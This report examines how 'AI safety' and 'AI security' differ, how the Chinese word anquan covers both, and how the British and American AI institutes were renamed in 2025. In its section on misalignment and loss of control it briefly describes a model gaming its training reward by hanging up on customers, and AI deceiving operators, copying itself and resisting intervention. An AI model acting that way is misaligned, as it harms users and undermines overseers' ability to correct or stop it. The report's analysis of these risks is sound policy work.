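# From AI safety to AI security: the 2025 renaming of the British and American institutes and the Chinese term anquan

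## What safety, security and anquan mean

AI safety and AI security are two English names for work on harm done by or to artificial intelligence. English speakers distinguish the two words, and engineers have built separate disciplines around them. Chinese has a single word for both, *anquan* (安全). The difference became politically important in 2025, when the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and the US government turned its own AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Some observers think Western governments were moving toward the Chinese usage. Others think Western officials still mean something different by security than Chinese officials mean by *anquan*, and some think the institutes' names changed more than their work. These questions bear on whether Chinese and Western researchers can work together on AI systems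 that pursue the wrong goals, and whether their governments will let them.

### Safety and security

In English engineering usage, safety is freedom from unacceptable harm that a system causes, with or without an attacker. Zhao (2026), in *此安全非彼安全* (roughly, "this anquan is not that anquan"), takes the formal wording from ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide for standards writers, which defines safety as freedom from intolerable risk, where risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. An aircraft that could crash may therefore still be safe if crashes are rare enough for regulators and passengers to tolerate.

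Security is the protection of systems, people or states against hostile or unauthorised action. The standard Zhao cites for it, ISO/IEC 27000, covers only information security, which means keeping information confidential, intact and available. It leaves out guards at a gate, checks on suppliers and much else that English speakers call security.

A safety engineer lists hazards, estimates how often parts fail or people make mistakes, and adds protections until the remaining risk is tolerable. A security engineer lists what is worth stealing or breaking, who might try and how, and may then hire someone to attempt a break-in. The methods differ mostly because security involves an adversary, such as a saboteur who may study the inspection schedule. A failure rate measured over a million ordinary journeys is good evidence about worn parts but poor evidence about an intruder, who will look for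 a weakness that ordinary journeys never expose.

Bloomfield and Rushby, specialists in critical systems such as flight controls, describe their field's classical usage in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025). Safety concerns the harm a system may do to its environment, and security concerns the harm the environment may do to the system. Zhao uses the direction of harm as a quick test for telling the two apart, while conceding that it is not a complete definition.

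On a wet road in low sun, a car that uses a camera to stay in its lane might mistake a strip of tar for a lane marking and steer toward the barrier. This is a safety problem because the car endangers the people in and around it, even though no part has failed and nobody has attacked it. Vehicle engineers have a standard for such problems, ISO 21448, which covers the "safety of the intended functionality". It addresses the risk that remains when everything works as designed but the design is not good enough.

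Now suppose that an intruder gets into the same car through its wireless software updates and changes the threshold at which the camera recognises a lane. This is a security problem, because the harm runs from the environment to the car. But the car then steers toward the barrier exactly as before, and from that moment the harm runs from the car to its environment. Zhao uses almost this case to show how a security breach can defeat a safety argument. A manufacturer may have shown that it has a remedy for every hazard it identified, but the argument still fails if someone can get a forged update past the signature check. Reviewers who think only of hazards will ask whether the list of hazards was complete, and nobody will ask for a list of likely attackers. Safety features can also weaken security, since intruders can get in through remote diagnostic ports and emergency maintenance passwords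 that exist to keep machines safe. The test is therefore better at classifying each step in a chain of events than at classifying whole accidents.

Whether a problem concerns safety or security also depends on what counts as the system. Bloomfield and Rushby insist that hazards lie in the environment, so discussing safety makes sense only after someone has drawn the boundary between system and environment. They point out that the US aviation regulator certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, but never software on its own. A carmaker treats the car as the system, while an interior ministry may treat the whole country as the system and a fleet of unreliable cars as a danger in its environment. If only the direction of harm mattered, the same fleet could be a safety problem for the carmaker and a security problem for the ministry. Most English speakers would still hesitate to say "security"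 where nobody means any harm, so the definition above requires a hostile or unauthorised act and does not rest on direction.

People who work on AI have not kept strictly to this classical usage. Bloomfield and Rushby remark that the AI community uses "safety" as an umbrella term for a wide range of harms. For its report *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), Concordia AI, an organisation that tracks Chinese work on the subject, defined AI safety as protection against broadly harmful consequences of AI systems, whether from accidents or misuse. It defined AI security as preventing attacks on the AI systems themselves, such as theft of a model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that are needed to run the model), tampering with its data, or a break-in at the building where developers train it.

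### One word in Chinese

The word anquan is enough for Chinese speakers in most situations because it usually comes at the end of a compound, and the first part indicates what kind of protection is meant.

| Chinese | Pinyin | Usual English | What settles the meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 国家安全 | *guojia anquan* | national security | The thing to protect is a state |
| 网络安全 | *wangluo anquan* | cybersecurity | The danger is an attack over a network |
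| 功能安全 | *gongneng anquan* | functional safety | An established engineering field that deals with malfunctions |
| 预期功能安全 | *yuqi gongneng anquan* | safety of the intended functionality | The Chinese counterpart of ISO 21448 fixes the term |
| 人工智能安全 | *rengong zhineng anquan* | AI safety or AI security | Nothing in the compound |

Laws and technical standards have fixed many of these terms. China's Cybersecurity Law and Data Security Law both have *anquan* in their titles, and so does the Chinese counterpart of the international standard for functional safety in road vehicles. Chinese engineers do not take *gongneng anquan* (functional safety) to mean protection from hackers. But the Chinese and English terms do not always match. A national standard on vehicle gateways has "information security" (信息安全) in its Chinese title and "cybersecurity" in its English title.

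Zhao observes that even with these compounds, Chinese has no clear term for safety in general. "Functional anquan" names only one branch of the subject, "system anquan" could also mean the security of systems, and plain anquan covers security as well. The problem is worst when an author wants to relate the two ideas. English-speaking engineers call the practice of bringing possible attacks into a safety argument "security-informed safety", which translates word for word into Chinese as 安全知悉的安全, or "anquan-informed anquan". Zhao's complaint is that Chinese engineers must explain the difference each time because titles, keywords, course names and review checklists have no way to mark it, not that they are unaware of it. He therefore proposes a separate word, *anbao* (安保), for security in technical writing.

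No long engineering tradition has fixed the meaning of *rengong zhineng anquan* (AI safety or AI security), so readers rely on context. At an international AI safety summit it plainly means safety, as DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) points out. DigiChina is a Stanford University project that translates and analyses Chinese technology policy. Inside China the term has both meanings, and anquan is also an important political term. Balancing development and anquan is among Xi Jinping's core messages, and DigiChina translates the word there as "security". A Chinese official who speaks of *rengong zhineng anquan* may be thinking of faulty models, stolen models or the stability of the state, and may well not have chosen between them, because the Chinese term covers all three.

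No ordinary English word covers the whole range of anquan, so a translator has to choose between "safety" and "security". "AI safety" makes English readers think of accidents, badly behaved models and the researchers who study them, while "AI security" makes them think of hackers, spies and the state.

DigiChina's translators rendered anquan as "security" in the title of *Key Chinese Think Tank's "AI Security White Paper"* (2019), their version of a framework published in 2018 by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government think tank. The paper covers tampering and data leaks, as an English reader would expect from that title, but also biased training data, algorithms that nobody can explain and the unemployment that automation may bring, which it calls a "societal security risk". "Safety" would have prepared readers for the biased data, but not for the long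 passages on AI as a tool for censorship, monitoring public opinion and defending networks, all of which the paper also treats as anquan. The translators did use "safety" where English idiom requires it, as in "personal safety", but they were not entirely consistent, since both "public safety" and "public security" appear, probably for the same Chinese words.

When a Chinese text leaves the meaning of anquan open, Concordia AI's analysts write "AI safety/security". The phrase is awkward, but it preserves the ambiguity of the original. Readers then have to decide for themselves which meaning applies.

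### Misalignment, loss of control and misuse

People who worry about advanced AI mostly have three dangers in mind, whichever label they prefer, and the dangers are easier to define than the labels.

Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. For example, if a company rewards its customer-service model for short calls, the model may learn to hang up on difficult customers. This does well by the measure used in training but isn't what the company wanted.

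Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. The customer-service model is misaligned, but nobody has lost control of it, because the company can retrain it or switch it off once someone notices the problem. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) lists abilities that might lead to loss of control, including deceiving operators, self-copying without help, and adapting to attempts to intervene. Researchers usually have misalignment in mind as the cause, since a system that shared its operators' goals would have little reason to resist them. Control could also fail for more ordinary reasons, such as a broken off switch.

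Misuse is harm done by a person who uses an AI system for a bad purpose, such as a criminal who gets a model to help write malicious software or a terrorist who asks one about a pathogen. The model may be behaving just as its user wants.

Of the three, only misuse requires a hostile person. The customer-service model's behaviour, or a system's escape from its operators, can be explained without anyone intending harm. A saboteur might train a model to be misaligned on purpose, but the definitions do not require one, and the British officials accordingly described loss of control as an accident to avoid. Governments had made the same division in *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government. The signatories, including China, traced the substantial risks of the most capable models to "intentional misuse" or to "unintended issues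 of control relating to alignment with human intent".

Misuse is an awkward case for the directional test. The harm runs from the AI system to its victims, which makes it a safety matter, but a hostile person causes it, and security means protection against hostile people. The signatories at Bletchley listed misuse among the "safety risks" of AI. Concordia AI did too, but allowed that using AI for cyberattacks or for biological and chemical weapons can also count as a security issue. An official can therefore move misuse from one heading to the other and still be using both words correctly.

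### The first institutes

The Bletchley Declaration came out of the first global AI Safety Summit, which the British government held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union took part. Some people fiercely opposed inviting China, according to DigiChina, but China sent a delegation led by Wu Zhaohui, then vice minister of science and technology. Wu stressed at the opening session that AI must remain under human control.

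The summit was also the starting point for a new kind of public body. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) traces the British one to April 2023, when the government announced a "Foundation Model Taskforce" to concentrate its efforts on the most advanced models. This became the Frontier AI Taskforce in September. On 26 October, a few days before the summit, the prime minister announced that it would become a permanent AI Safety Institute, as the then science secretary told a House of Lords committee in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (Donelan, 2023). The United States announced its own institute in November and housed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an agency of the Department of Commerce. Japan followed in February 2024. The British institute had around £100 million and dozens of researchers, while the American one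 had $10 million and about a dozen staff.

The main work of these bodies was evaluation, the structured testing of what an AI model can do or tends to do. Araujo and colleagues group the rest of their work into research, standards and cooperation with other governments and with industry. None of the three bodies had regulatory powers. British ministers gave theirs the mission of minimising surprise from rapid advances in AI. They said it would not certify any system as safe and would have no say over whether a company released a model. They argued for a state body partly on the grounds that companies had no common standard for testing their own models, and that only a government could run tests that required sensitive national security knowledge.

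The founding document of the British AI Safety Institute contains the sentence "Both AI safety and security are in scope," and the first tests the institute planned covered both. They included tests for abilities that could help malicious people, such as aid with cybercrime or with biological and chemical science, and for abilities that might lead to loss of control. The institute also planned to test for harms to society, including bias and manipulation, and to try to break the safeguards on AI systems to see how strong they were.

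The Declaration's signatories had also resolved to support an "internationally inclusive network" of research on the safety of the most advanced models. Chinese representatives attended the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, but China was not among the countries that committed there to a network of safety institutes. The US Commerce Department convened the network's first meeting in San Francisco that November with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Individual Chinese experts joined some of the sessions. DigiChina's analysts could not establish whether the organisers had kept China out or Beijing had been slow to set up a body that could join. China presented its own counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, only in February 2025.

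## How the British and American institutes were renamed in 2025

China presented its counterpart to the safety institutes in February 2025, the same month that Britain renamed its own. On 14 February Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, told the Munich Security Conference, a yearly meeting of defence and foreign-policy officials, that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The AI Action Summit in Paris, the successor to the Bletchley and Seoul summits, had ended days earlier. JD Vance, the US vice president, had said there that he came to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, reported in Fortune that Britain and the United States both declined to sign the summit's declaration. The British government cited concerns about global governance and national security.

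### Britain, February 2025

The UK government wrote in that day's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, that the new name would reflect a focus on serious AI risks "with security implications". It gave four examples, all of them misuse: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud, and child sexual abuse. The institute's first testing plans had included weapons and cybercrime but not fraud or child sexual abuse.

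Because of those two crimes, the institute set up a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. One of the team's first subjects was the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse. Earlier that month, the government had announced that it would outlaw possessing AI tools optimised for making such images. The institute would also work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence, with the National Cyber Security Centre, and with a newer body, the Laboratory for AI Security Research.

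Officials also said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Bias had been part of its remit: besides the planned tests, the 2023 founding paper proposed research on ways to find bias in training data. In the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, also from 2023, officials had promised to explore all the risks, from bias and misinformation to the unlikely case of humanity losing control of AI completely. The mention of freedom of speech is stranger, because it was not among the four areas the institute had chosen for its first tests. Kyle may have wanted to reassure people, some of them in Washington, who suspected that "AI safety" was a polite name for censorship.

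The press release did not mention loss of control, but Kyle did in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*. He said that the institute's scientists wanted to understand how AI could undermine human control, and that losing control of the most advanced systems would be catastrophic. He also cited the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for its warning that risks may come from "the models themselves" as well as from malicious users. Loss of control can happen without a hostile person, so an engineer would call it a safety problem, but Kyle put it under security without comment.

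Most of the speech was about people who use AI to do harm. Kyle described hackers who work for states and use AI to write malicious code, and thieves who stole $25 million by impersonating bank officials on a video call with live deepfakes. He also reported that in 2024 models had for the first time performed at PhD level on sets of chemistry and biology questions, and that the institute's testers had found ways around the safeguards of every model they examined. Kyle presented the trend as relevant to national security, though a good score on a set of questions does not by itself show that a model can help build a weapon.

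He said the new name brought the institute "into line with what most people would expect" of such a body. Its staff, he said, were scientists, not politicians, and should not be deciding what counts as bias. He added that their tests were no barrier to market access. This matched the press release, in which officials presented the change as a way to raise public confidence in AI and so speed up its use. The release also announced a partnership with Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, to explore the use of AI in public services.

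Kyle also instructed the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether openly released or not. He praised American companies for taking security risks seriously. He did not name China, but he probably had Chinese models in mind among others, since earlier in the speech he had cited DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose model had surprised the industry that winter, as a recent example of sudden innovation. The government would share the results with allies rather than publish them. In 2023 it had promised to make the institute's work available to the world, and to share test results with other countries where the models would be used, as far as it safely could. Limiting the results to allies excludes many of those countries, as well as China, which had signed the Bletchley Declaration.

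On 24 February Kyle (2025) explained the change in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons select committee on science, innovation and technology. He wrote that the new name matched public expectations. The press release had not said who would now look after bias, and Kyle wrote that his own department would do so through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a scheme that supports social and technical remedies for discrimination, and through its work on AI assurance, which is meant to ensure that the economy adopts AI safely and responsibly. He repeated Bengio's warning about the models themselves, but not his own remark in Munich that losing control would be catastrophic.

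In the press release, officials had said that national security and protection from crime would "become founding principles" of Britain's approach to AI "from today". Ten days later, in the written statement *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) gave a slightly different account, presenting this focus as a continuation. He wrote that these concerns would "continue to be a driving principle" and that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on".

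Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said in the press release that its focus had always been on security. This is largely true. The founding paper listed AI's potential to help malicious users first among the subjects for testing, and the original advisory board included people from national security. But the institute had also set out to measure bias and discrimination, and Hogarth's claim does not fit that work. Neither does Kyle's promise in the press release that the institute's work "won't change".

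The institute later dropped the word "safety" from its mission as well. In November 2024, on its first anniversary, the AI Safety Institute wrote that it existed to give governments an empirical understanding of "the safety of advanced AI" systems. The mission of the AI Security Institute, now part of the Cabinet Office, is to give them a scientific understanding of "the risks posed by advanced AI". The current mission contains neither "safety" nor "security". The institute still lists alignment and control among its research areas.

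### The United States, June 2025

President Biden's officials had made "safety" central to the American institute. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*, from May 2024, stated two principles, that beneficial AI depends on AI safety and that AI safety depends on science. Its three goals were to advance that science, spread the resulting practices, and support the organisations working on AI safety. One of Donald Trump's first acts after returning to office in January 2025 was to rescind Biden's 2023 executive order setting out guardrails for AI.

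Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, was still talking about safety a week before he dropped the word from the American institute's name. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes him as saying at an awards ceremony on 27 May that people want a place to go to ask "Is this a safe model?" He added that his department was not going to regulate.

On 3 June 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and stay within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Lutnick complained that censorship and regulation had for too long been disguised as national security. He promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators, but also that commercial AI would remain "secure to our national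 security standards". He evidently objected to how he thought his predecessors had used national security rather than to the idea itself, since he gave CAISI the job of applying it.

Much of CAISI's work continues that of the old institute. CAISI is to write guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and to help industry develop voluntary standards. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests of AI abilities that may threaten national security. These tests are to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. CAISI develops methods and does some of the testing with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies.

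CAISI's remaining tasks concern other countries. It is to assess the abilities of American and "adversary" AI systems, the adoption of foreign systems, and the state of international competition. It is to check adversaries' systems for security weaknesses and "malign foreign influence", including backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that someone builds into a system and can trigger later. It is also to represent American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and help ensure American "dominance" of international AI standards.

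Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) identified the task of opposing foreign regulation as new. Gina Raimondo, Lutnick's predecessor under Biden, had also cared who wrote the rules and wanted them to come from "societies that uphold human rights, safety, and trust". But she proposed to write them with allies, through a network of safety institutes. Lutnick's wording covers any foreign government that burdens an American company, which could easily include an ally.

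The new British name replaced "safety" with "security", while the American name refers to standards and innovation and contains neither word. The American move toward security is in the mandate. In Lutnick's statement, "safety" appears only in the old institute's name, while "security" recurs through the list of tasks. By March 2026, CAISI's focus areas included protecting American AI from adversaries and tracking the competition between the United States and China (NIST, 2026).

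Lutnick's list also differs from Kyle's speech in leaving out loss of control, nor does it mention misalignment. It includes "covert, malicious behavior", which is close to what researchers fear from a badly misaligned model, but only as something to look for in adversaries' systems. The word "demonstrable" may have excluded dangers that officials considered speculative. Still, CAISI's general task of evaluating what AI systems can do is broad enough to include work on loss of control and misalignment if its leaders want it.

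### The old and new mandates

| | Britain, 2023 | Britain, February 2025 | United States, May 2024 | United States, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Minimise surprise from rapid advances in AI | Build evidence on the most serious risks, to help keep the country safe | Advance the science and practice of AI safety | Serve as industry's main contact in government for testing and research |
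| Misuse | Cybercrime, biological and chemical science, weapons, disinformation | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud, child sexual abuse | "Potential and emerging risks", with no examples | Cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons |
| Loss of control | One of four areas for early tests | Absent from the press release, present in Kyle's speech | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
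| Bias and discrimination | Part of one of the four areas | Left to other parts of the department | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Foreign models | Not singled out | Tests of models from any country | Not singled out | Tests of adversaries' models, including for backdoors |
| Other countries | Share results where models are in use, if safe | Share results with allies | Build a network of safety institutes | Oppose burdensome foreign rules and seek "dominance" in standards |
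| Regulatory power | None | None | None | None |

The British paper of 2023 is a long policy document, while the American texts are press releases, so a gap in the American columns is weak evidence that officials had ruled a subject out. The evidence for the British change on bias is stronger, because ministers listed the subject in 2023 and explicitly excluded it in 2025.

### First reactions

Journalists disagreed about whether the British announcement broadened or narrowed the institute's role. MLex's *UK changes AI ‘Safety’ to ‘Security’ Institute with new cybercrime, CSAM remit* (2025) described the role as broader, because the institute would now look at fraud and child sexual abuse material (CSAM) as well as the more existential risks. Meyer saw it as narrower, writing that the institute was no longer watching for harms to society and no longer appeared to be focusing on the chance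 of AI "running amok". He thought the change was part of a British strategy of falling into line with Trump.

Meyer was right that the institute's remit no longer included bias, and MLex was right that it now included crime. Kyle's speech contradicts Meyer on loss of control. Fortune first published Meyer's article at 12:01 a.m. London time on 14 February, before Kyle spoke, so Meyer could not have taken the speech into account. Anyone who read only the press release, in Beijing or Washington for example, might also have concluded that Britain had lost interest in loss of control.

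Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body in London, told Meyer that the government seemed to be signalling that bias and discrimination were no longer a priority. He warned that a range of harms might go unaddressed if the institute dropped them and nobody else had a plan. In his letter ten days later, Kyle named the programmes that would take up bias, which partly answers the complaint. He did not indicate that any of them would test the most advanced models for it, as the institute had intended to do.

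Khlaaf (2025), chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation that studies the power of the AI industry, was more worried about the institute's new partners than about the subjects it had dropped. She took the link with the defence laboratory as a sign that the government was turning to the use of advanced models in defence and national security. She argued that such models have weaknesses attackers can exploit, and that adversaries may be able to extract the sensitive data used to train them. She welcomed the signs that the institute might investigate this, but feared that superficial checks "under the banner of security" would clear these systems before they were ready.

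Khlaaf wanted independent evaluation of the kind engineers apply to safety-critical systems, kept apart from partnerships with industry. The demand was awkwardly timed, because the press release that renamed the institute also announced a government agreement with Anthropic. A different unit of government made the agreement, which concerned public services and scientific research, but Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in the release that the company would keep working closely with the institute on evaluating AI.

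Americans disagreed about how much had changed. *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (MacKenzie, 2025) includes the response of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, which welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" and credited support from both parties, industry and the public. The task list partly supports this view, because it still includes model testing and voluntary agreements with companies. Some people had feared that the new administration would close the institute, and to them a new name was a minor loss.

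In an opinion piece that Harvard's Kennedy School republished in part, Paulo Carvao (2025) argued that the change, which added a single letter to the acronym AISI, marked a pivot between "two competing visions for AI governance". One put long-term risk and public accountability first, and the other put innovation, speed and global competitiveness ahead of everything else. His best evidence is that the American institute, which had helped to found a network for cooperation on safety, now had orders to resist foreign rules. The evidence from its testing programme is weaker. His dispute with the advocacy group depends largely on whether an institute is better judged by the purposes officials state or by the tests it runs, and in June 2025 only the purposes were available.

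### The network and the later American names

The international network was the next to drop "safety" from its name. In its mission statement of 21 November 2024, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), as it was first called, promised "a new phase of international cooperation on AI safety". Its members set four priorities: research, testing, shared guidance on how to interpret tests, and the inclusion of countries at every level of development.

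In early December 2025 the members met in San Diego, alongside the large AI research conference NeurIPS, and confirmed the network's new name as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* is dated 9 December, although MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) dates the statement to Monday 8 December. The official reason was that the network's priorities had evolved and the science of measuring and evaluating AI had to keep pace with the technology. British officials called this a "re-focus". They did not explain why the members had dropped "safety", but by then neither the United States, which had convened the network, nor Britain had an institute with that word in its name.

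The international network's new name contains neither "safety" nor "security", and members have described its purpose differently. In *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from early 2026, the AI Security Institute wrote of building trust and supporting confident adoption. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) gave CAISI's aims in the network as promoting innovation, reflecting American values and countering "authoritarian influence". NIST also credited CAISI with founding the network in November 2024, seven months before CAISI had that name. Some members kept "safety" or "security" in the names of their own institutes. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists contributions from the Singapore AI Safety Institute,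 the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute and a French institute whose English name includes "Evaluation and Security".

On 29 May 2026 NIST also renamed the AI Safety Institute Consortium, a group of more than 280 organisations that advised on standards. It is now the NIST AI Consortium, and MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* (2026) describes its new emphasis as measurement, innovation and adoption. One of its six task groups still deals with the effects of bias, a subject that Britain removed from its own institute's work.

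CAISI has since become NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The name was in use by 12 October 2026, when CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. The wording comes from an executive order that Trump signed in late September, which TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* describes. The order directs agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or SI, instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in official communications, though not in legal texts.

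Researchers have long used "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far beyond human ability. Trump's order instead defines SI as the technologies that federal law already calls artificial intelligence, though it gave officials 60 days to develop a possible new definition. NIST's description of the centre kept the six tasks from June 2025 almost word for word, but replaced "AI" with "SI" and dropped the references to NIST's Information Technology Laboratory.

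## The case that Western usage moved toward anquan

The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, published *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* on 14 February 2025, the day Kyle announced the new British name. The Center remarked that Chinese speakers use one word, anquan, for both safety and security, including when they discuss AI. It did not claim that British officials were adopting Chinese usage, and it thought the new name reflected a "potentially dangerous narrowing of focus".

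The remark still suggests an argument. A government might stop speaking of protecting people everywhere from AI and start speaking of protecting the nation. If it also tied this protection to economic growth and gave one institution responsibility for accidents, crime, weapons and foreign threats under one word, its officials would be talking about AI much as Chinese officials do when they use anquan. Nobody seems to have defended this argument as a whole. This report has reconstructed it from parts made by different writers, most of whom don't mention China.

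### From humanity to the nation

The British institute's mission in 2023 was to minimise surprise from AI both to Britain and to humanity. In Munich, Kyle instead justified the new name by citing the risks that AI poses to the British people, their way of life and the country's "sovereignty and stability". In the UK government's press release, he promised to protect the citizens of Britain and its allies from anyone who would use AI against "our institutions, democratic values, and way of life". Four months later Lutnick went further, telling CAISI to test for dangers to national security and to represent American interests abroad.

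Some observers noticed the change at the time. The Center for AI Policy linked the new British name to a wider trend of governments treating technology as a form of national power. Thian's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* described a shift from building reliable and ethical systems to fighting attacks and crimes that involve AI. Khlaaf had drawn a similar conclusion from the institute's partnership with the defence laboratory.

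Chinese officials also connect the people with the state when they explain anquan. The Chinese government's white paper *China's National Security in the New Era* (Foreign Languages Press, 2025) describes an approach centred on the people, grounded in politics and aimed at protecting national interests. The Chinese text uses anquan for both the people and the political system, but the official translation has "the safety of the people" and "political security", which makes them look like separate ideas in English. Kyle's list likewise begins with people and ends with sovereignty and stability, and he puts all of it under "security".

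This part of the argument holds up fairly well, though the change was smaller than the quotations suggest. British ministers had always put Britain alongside humanity in the institute's mission, and in 2023 they justified a state body partly by the need for sensitive national security knowledge. Dong, a Chinese critic, would date the state's involvement earlier still, arguing in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that terms such as "safety case" (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use) and "responsible scaling" have "quietly doubled as tools of industrial policy". In Dong's view they shield certain firms, control market entry and lend respectability to export controls. If that is right, Western governments were already pursuing national interests while they spoke of safety, and the new names mostly made this easier to see.

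The states that officials want to protect also differ. Kyle spoke of a democratic way of life, while the white paper explains political security mainly as keeping the Communist Party in power. But the argument requires only that "security" now refers to the state as well as to people, as it clearly does in Kyle's speech.

### Growth and security together

Chinese officials have a set phrase for the relation between anquan and growth, 统筹发展和安全 (*tongchou fazhan he anquan*), "to coordinate development and security". *Tongchou* means planning several things as a single whole. The Center for Strategic Translation traces the phrase to a speech Xi Jinping gave at a 2014 conference on foreign affairs (*Integrating Development and Security, Consolidating a Protective Barrier Around the State*).

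The phrase mattered because it amended Deng Xiaoping's slogan "development is the fixed principle". Deng had rallied the party around that slogan in 1992, and officials put growth first for about three decades. For several years after 2014, Xi's phrase appeared only in documents about security or in the security chapters of broader ones, and development was still the first priority in the 2016 five-year plan. The phrase spread faster from 2018. The party's Central Committee endorsed it in 2020, and in 2021 it got its own section in a five-year plan for the first time. The Center's editors think the slow start may show the limits of Xi's power in his first term.

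Chen Wenqing, then head of the Ministry of State Security, China's main intelligence agency, explained the phrase in the *People's Daily* on the last day of 2020. He compared development and security to the two wheels of a cart or the two wings of a bird, and wrote that development is the foundation of security and also depends on it. The Center's editors point out that Chen's ministry gained from this doctrine, which gave security officials a part in economic planning.

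By the time of the 2025 white paper, Chinese officials had rewritten Deng's slogan. The Chinese text says that development is a fixed principle and so is security, but the English version loses the allusion. Another sentence says in Chinese that failing to develop is the greatest insecurity, which Foreign Languages Press softens to "stagnation leads to insecurity". The government also calls new technologies the "critical frontier for balancing development and security".

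Chinese bodies apply the same idea to AI. Version 1.0 of the *AI Safety Governance Framework*, issued in 2024 by TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, calls for equal emphasis on development and security, and then for priority to the innovative development of AI. The China AI Safety and Development Association puts development before anquan in its Chinese name but reverses the order in English. DigiChina found it unsurprising that Beijing had charged one body with both, given how often Xi pairs them. Legislators added a clause on AI when they revised the Cybersecurity Law, and Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* took this as a sign of continued attention to development and safety. The clause created no new legal requirements, so in this case the pairing indicates only officials' priorities.

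Kyle's language in Munich came close to one half of Chen's doctrine. He said that "security and innovation go hand in hand," that the benefits of AI would be impossible unless the government dealt with the risks, and that the faster it could keep the nation safe, the faster people would use AI to create wealth. He repeated the first of these points in his written statement ten days later. It means the same as "security is the prerequisite for development," as a Chinese official might put it.

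The American version is closer to the other half, in which development is a source of security. In its June 2025 statement the U.S. Department of Commerce predicted that advances in AI would "enhance U.S. economic and national security". Lutnick also wanted commercial systems to meet national security standards, but he presented this as a condition on innovation, whereas Kyle had claimed that security would speed innovation up. The day after the statement, Carvao (2025) described the change of emphasis as one "from safety to secure innovation". He found the language somewhat contradictory, because CAISI was to uphold national security standards while Lutnick promised innovators that such standards would not limit them. Chen's essay has much the same difficulty, because he called development the party's top priority and then wrote that neither development nor security could come at the other's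 expense.

The similar wording may be the most striking part of the case, but Chinese and Western officials arrived at it from opposite directions. Xi used the pairing to raise security to the level of growth, in a system that had put growth first. Kyle and Lutnick used it to reassure companies that protection would not hold them back, and Kyle added that the institute's tests were no barrier to market access. The pairing was also not new in the West in 2025, which undermines the possible reply that the two sides still converged by moving toward each other. Raimondo's first principle in 2024, that beneficial AI depends on AI safety, has the same structure with the older word. The British government's 2010 national security strategy had treated national security and economic security as dependent on each other, four years before Xi introduced his phrase.

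In China the new doctrine gave security officials a part in planning the economy, while the British and American bodies gained no comparable say over economic policy and cannot stop a company from releasing a model. Most ministers who have to both promote and police an industry eventually say that the two jobs support each other, so the shared wording is weak evidence of a shared policy.

### One word for many dangers

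The white paper lists twenty areas that national anquan covers, among them politics, the military, food, the deep sea, data and artificial intelligence. The government also uses the paper to report a homicide rate of 0.44 per 100,000 people in 2024, an 11 per cent fall in workplace accidents, to 21,800, and cleaner air. English-speaking officials would usually put these under policing, industrial safety and the environment, but Chinese officials can treat them all as anquan, along with foreign infiltration and separatism.

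The list of areas in Xi's concept of national security has also grown. Yu Tiejun (2024), a professor of international relations at Peking University, notes that it covered eleven when Xi introduced the concept in 2014. This complicates any claim about convergence, because Western usage could widen for a decade without getting any closer to anquan.

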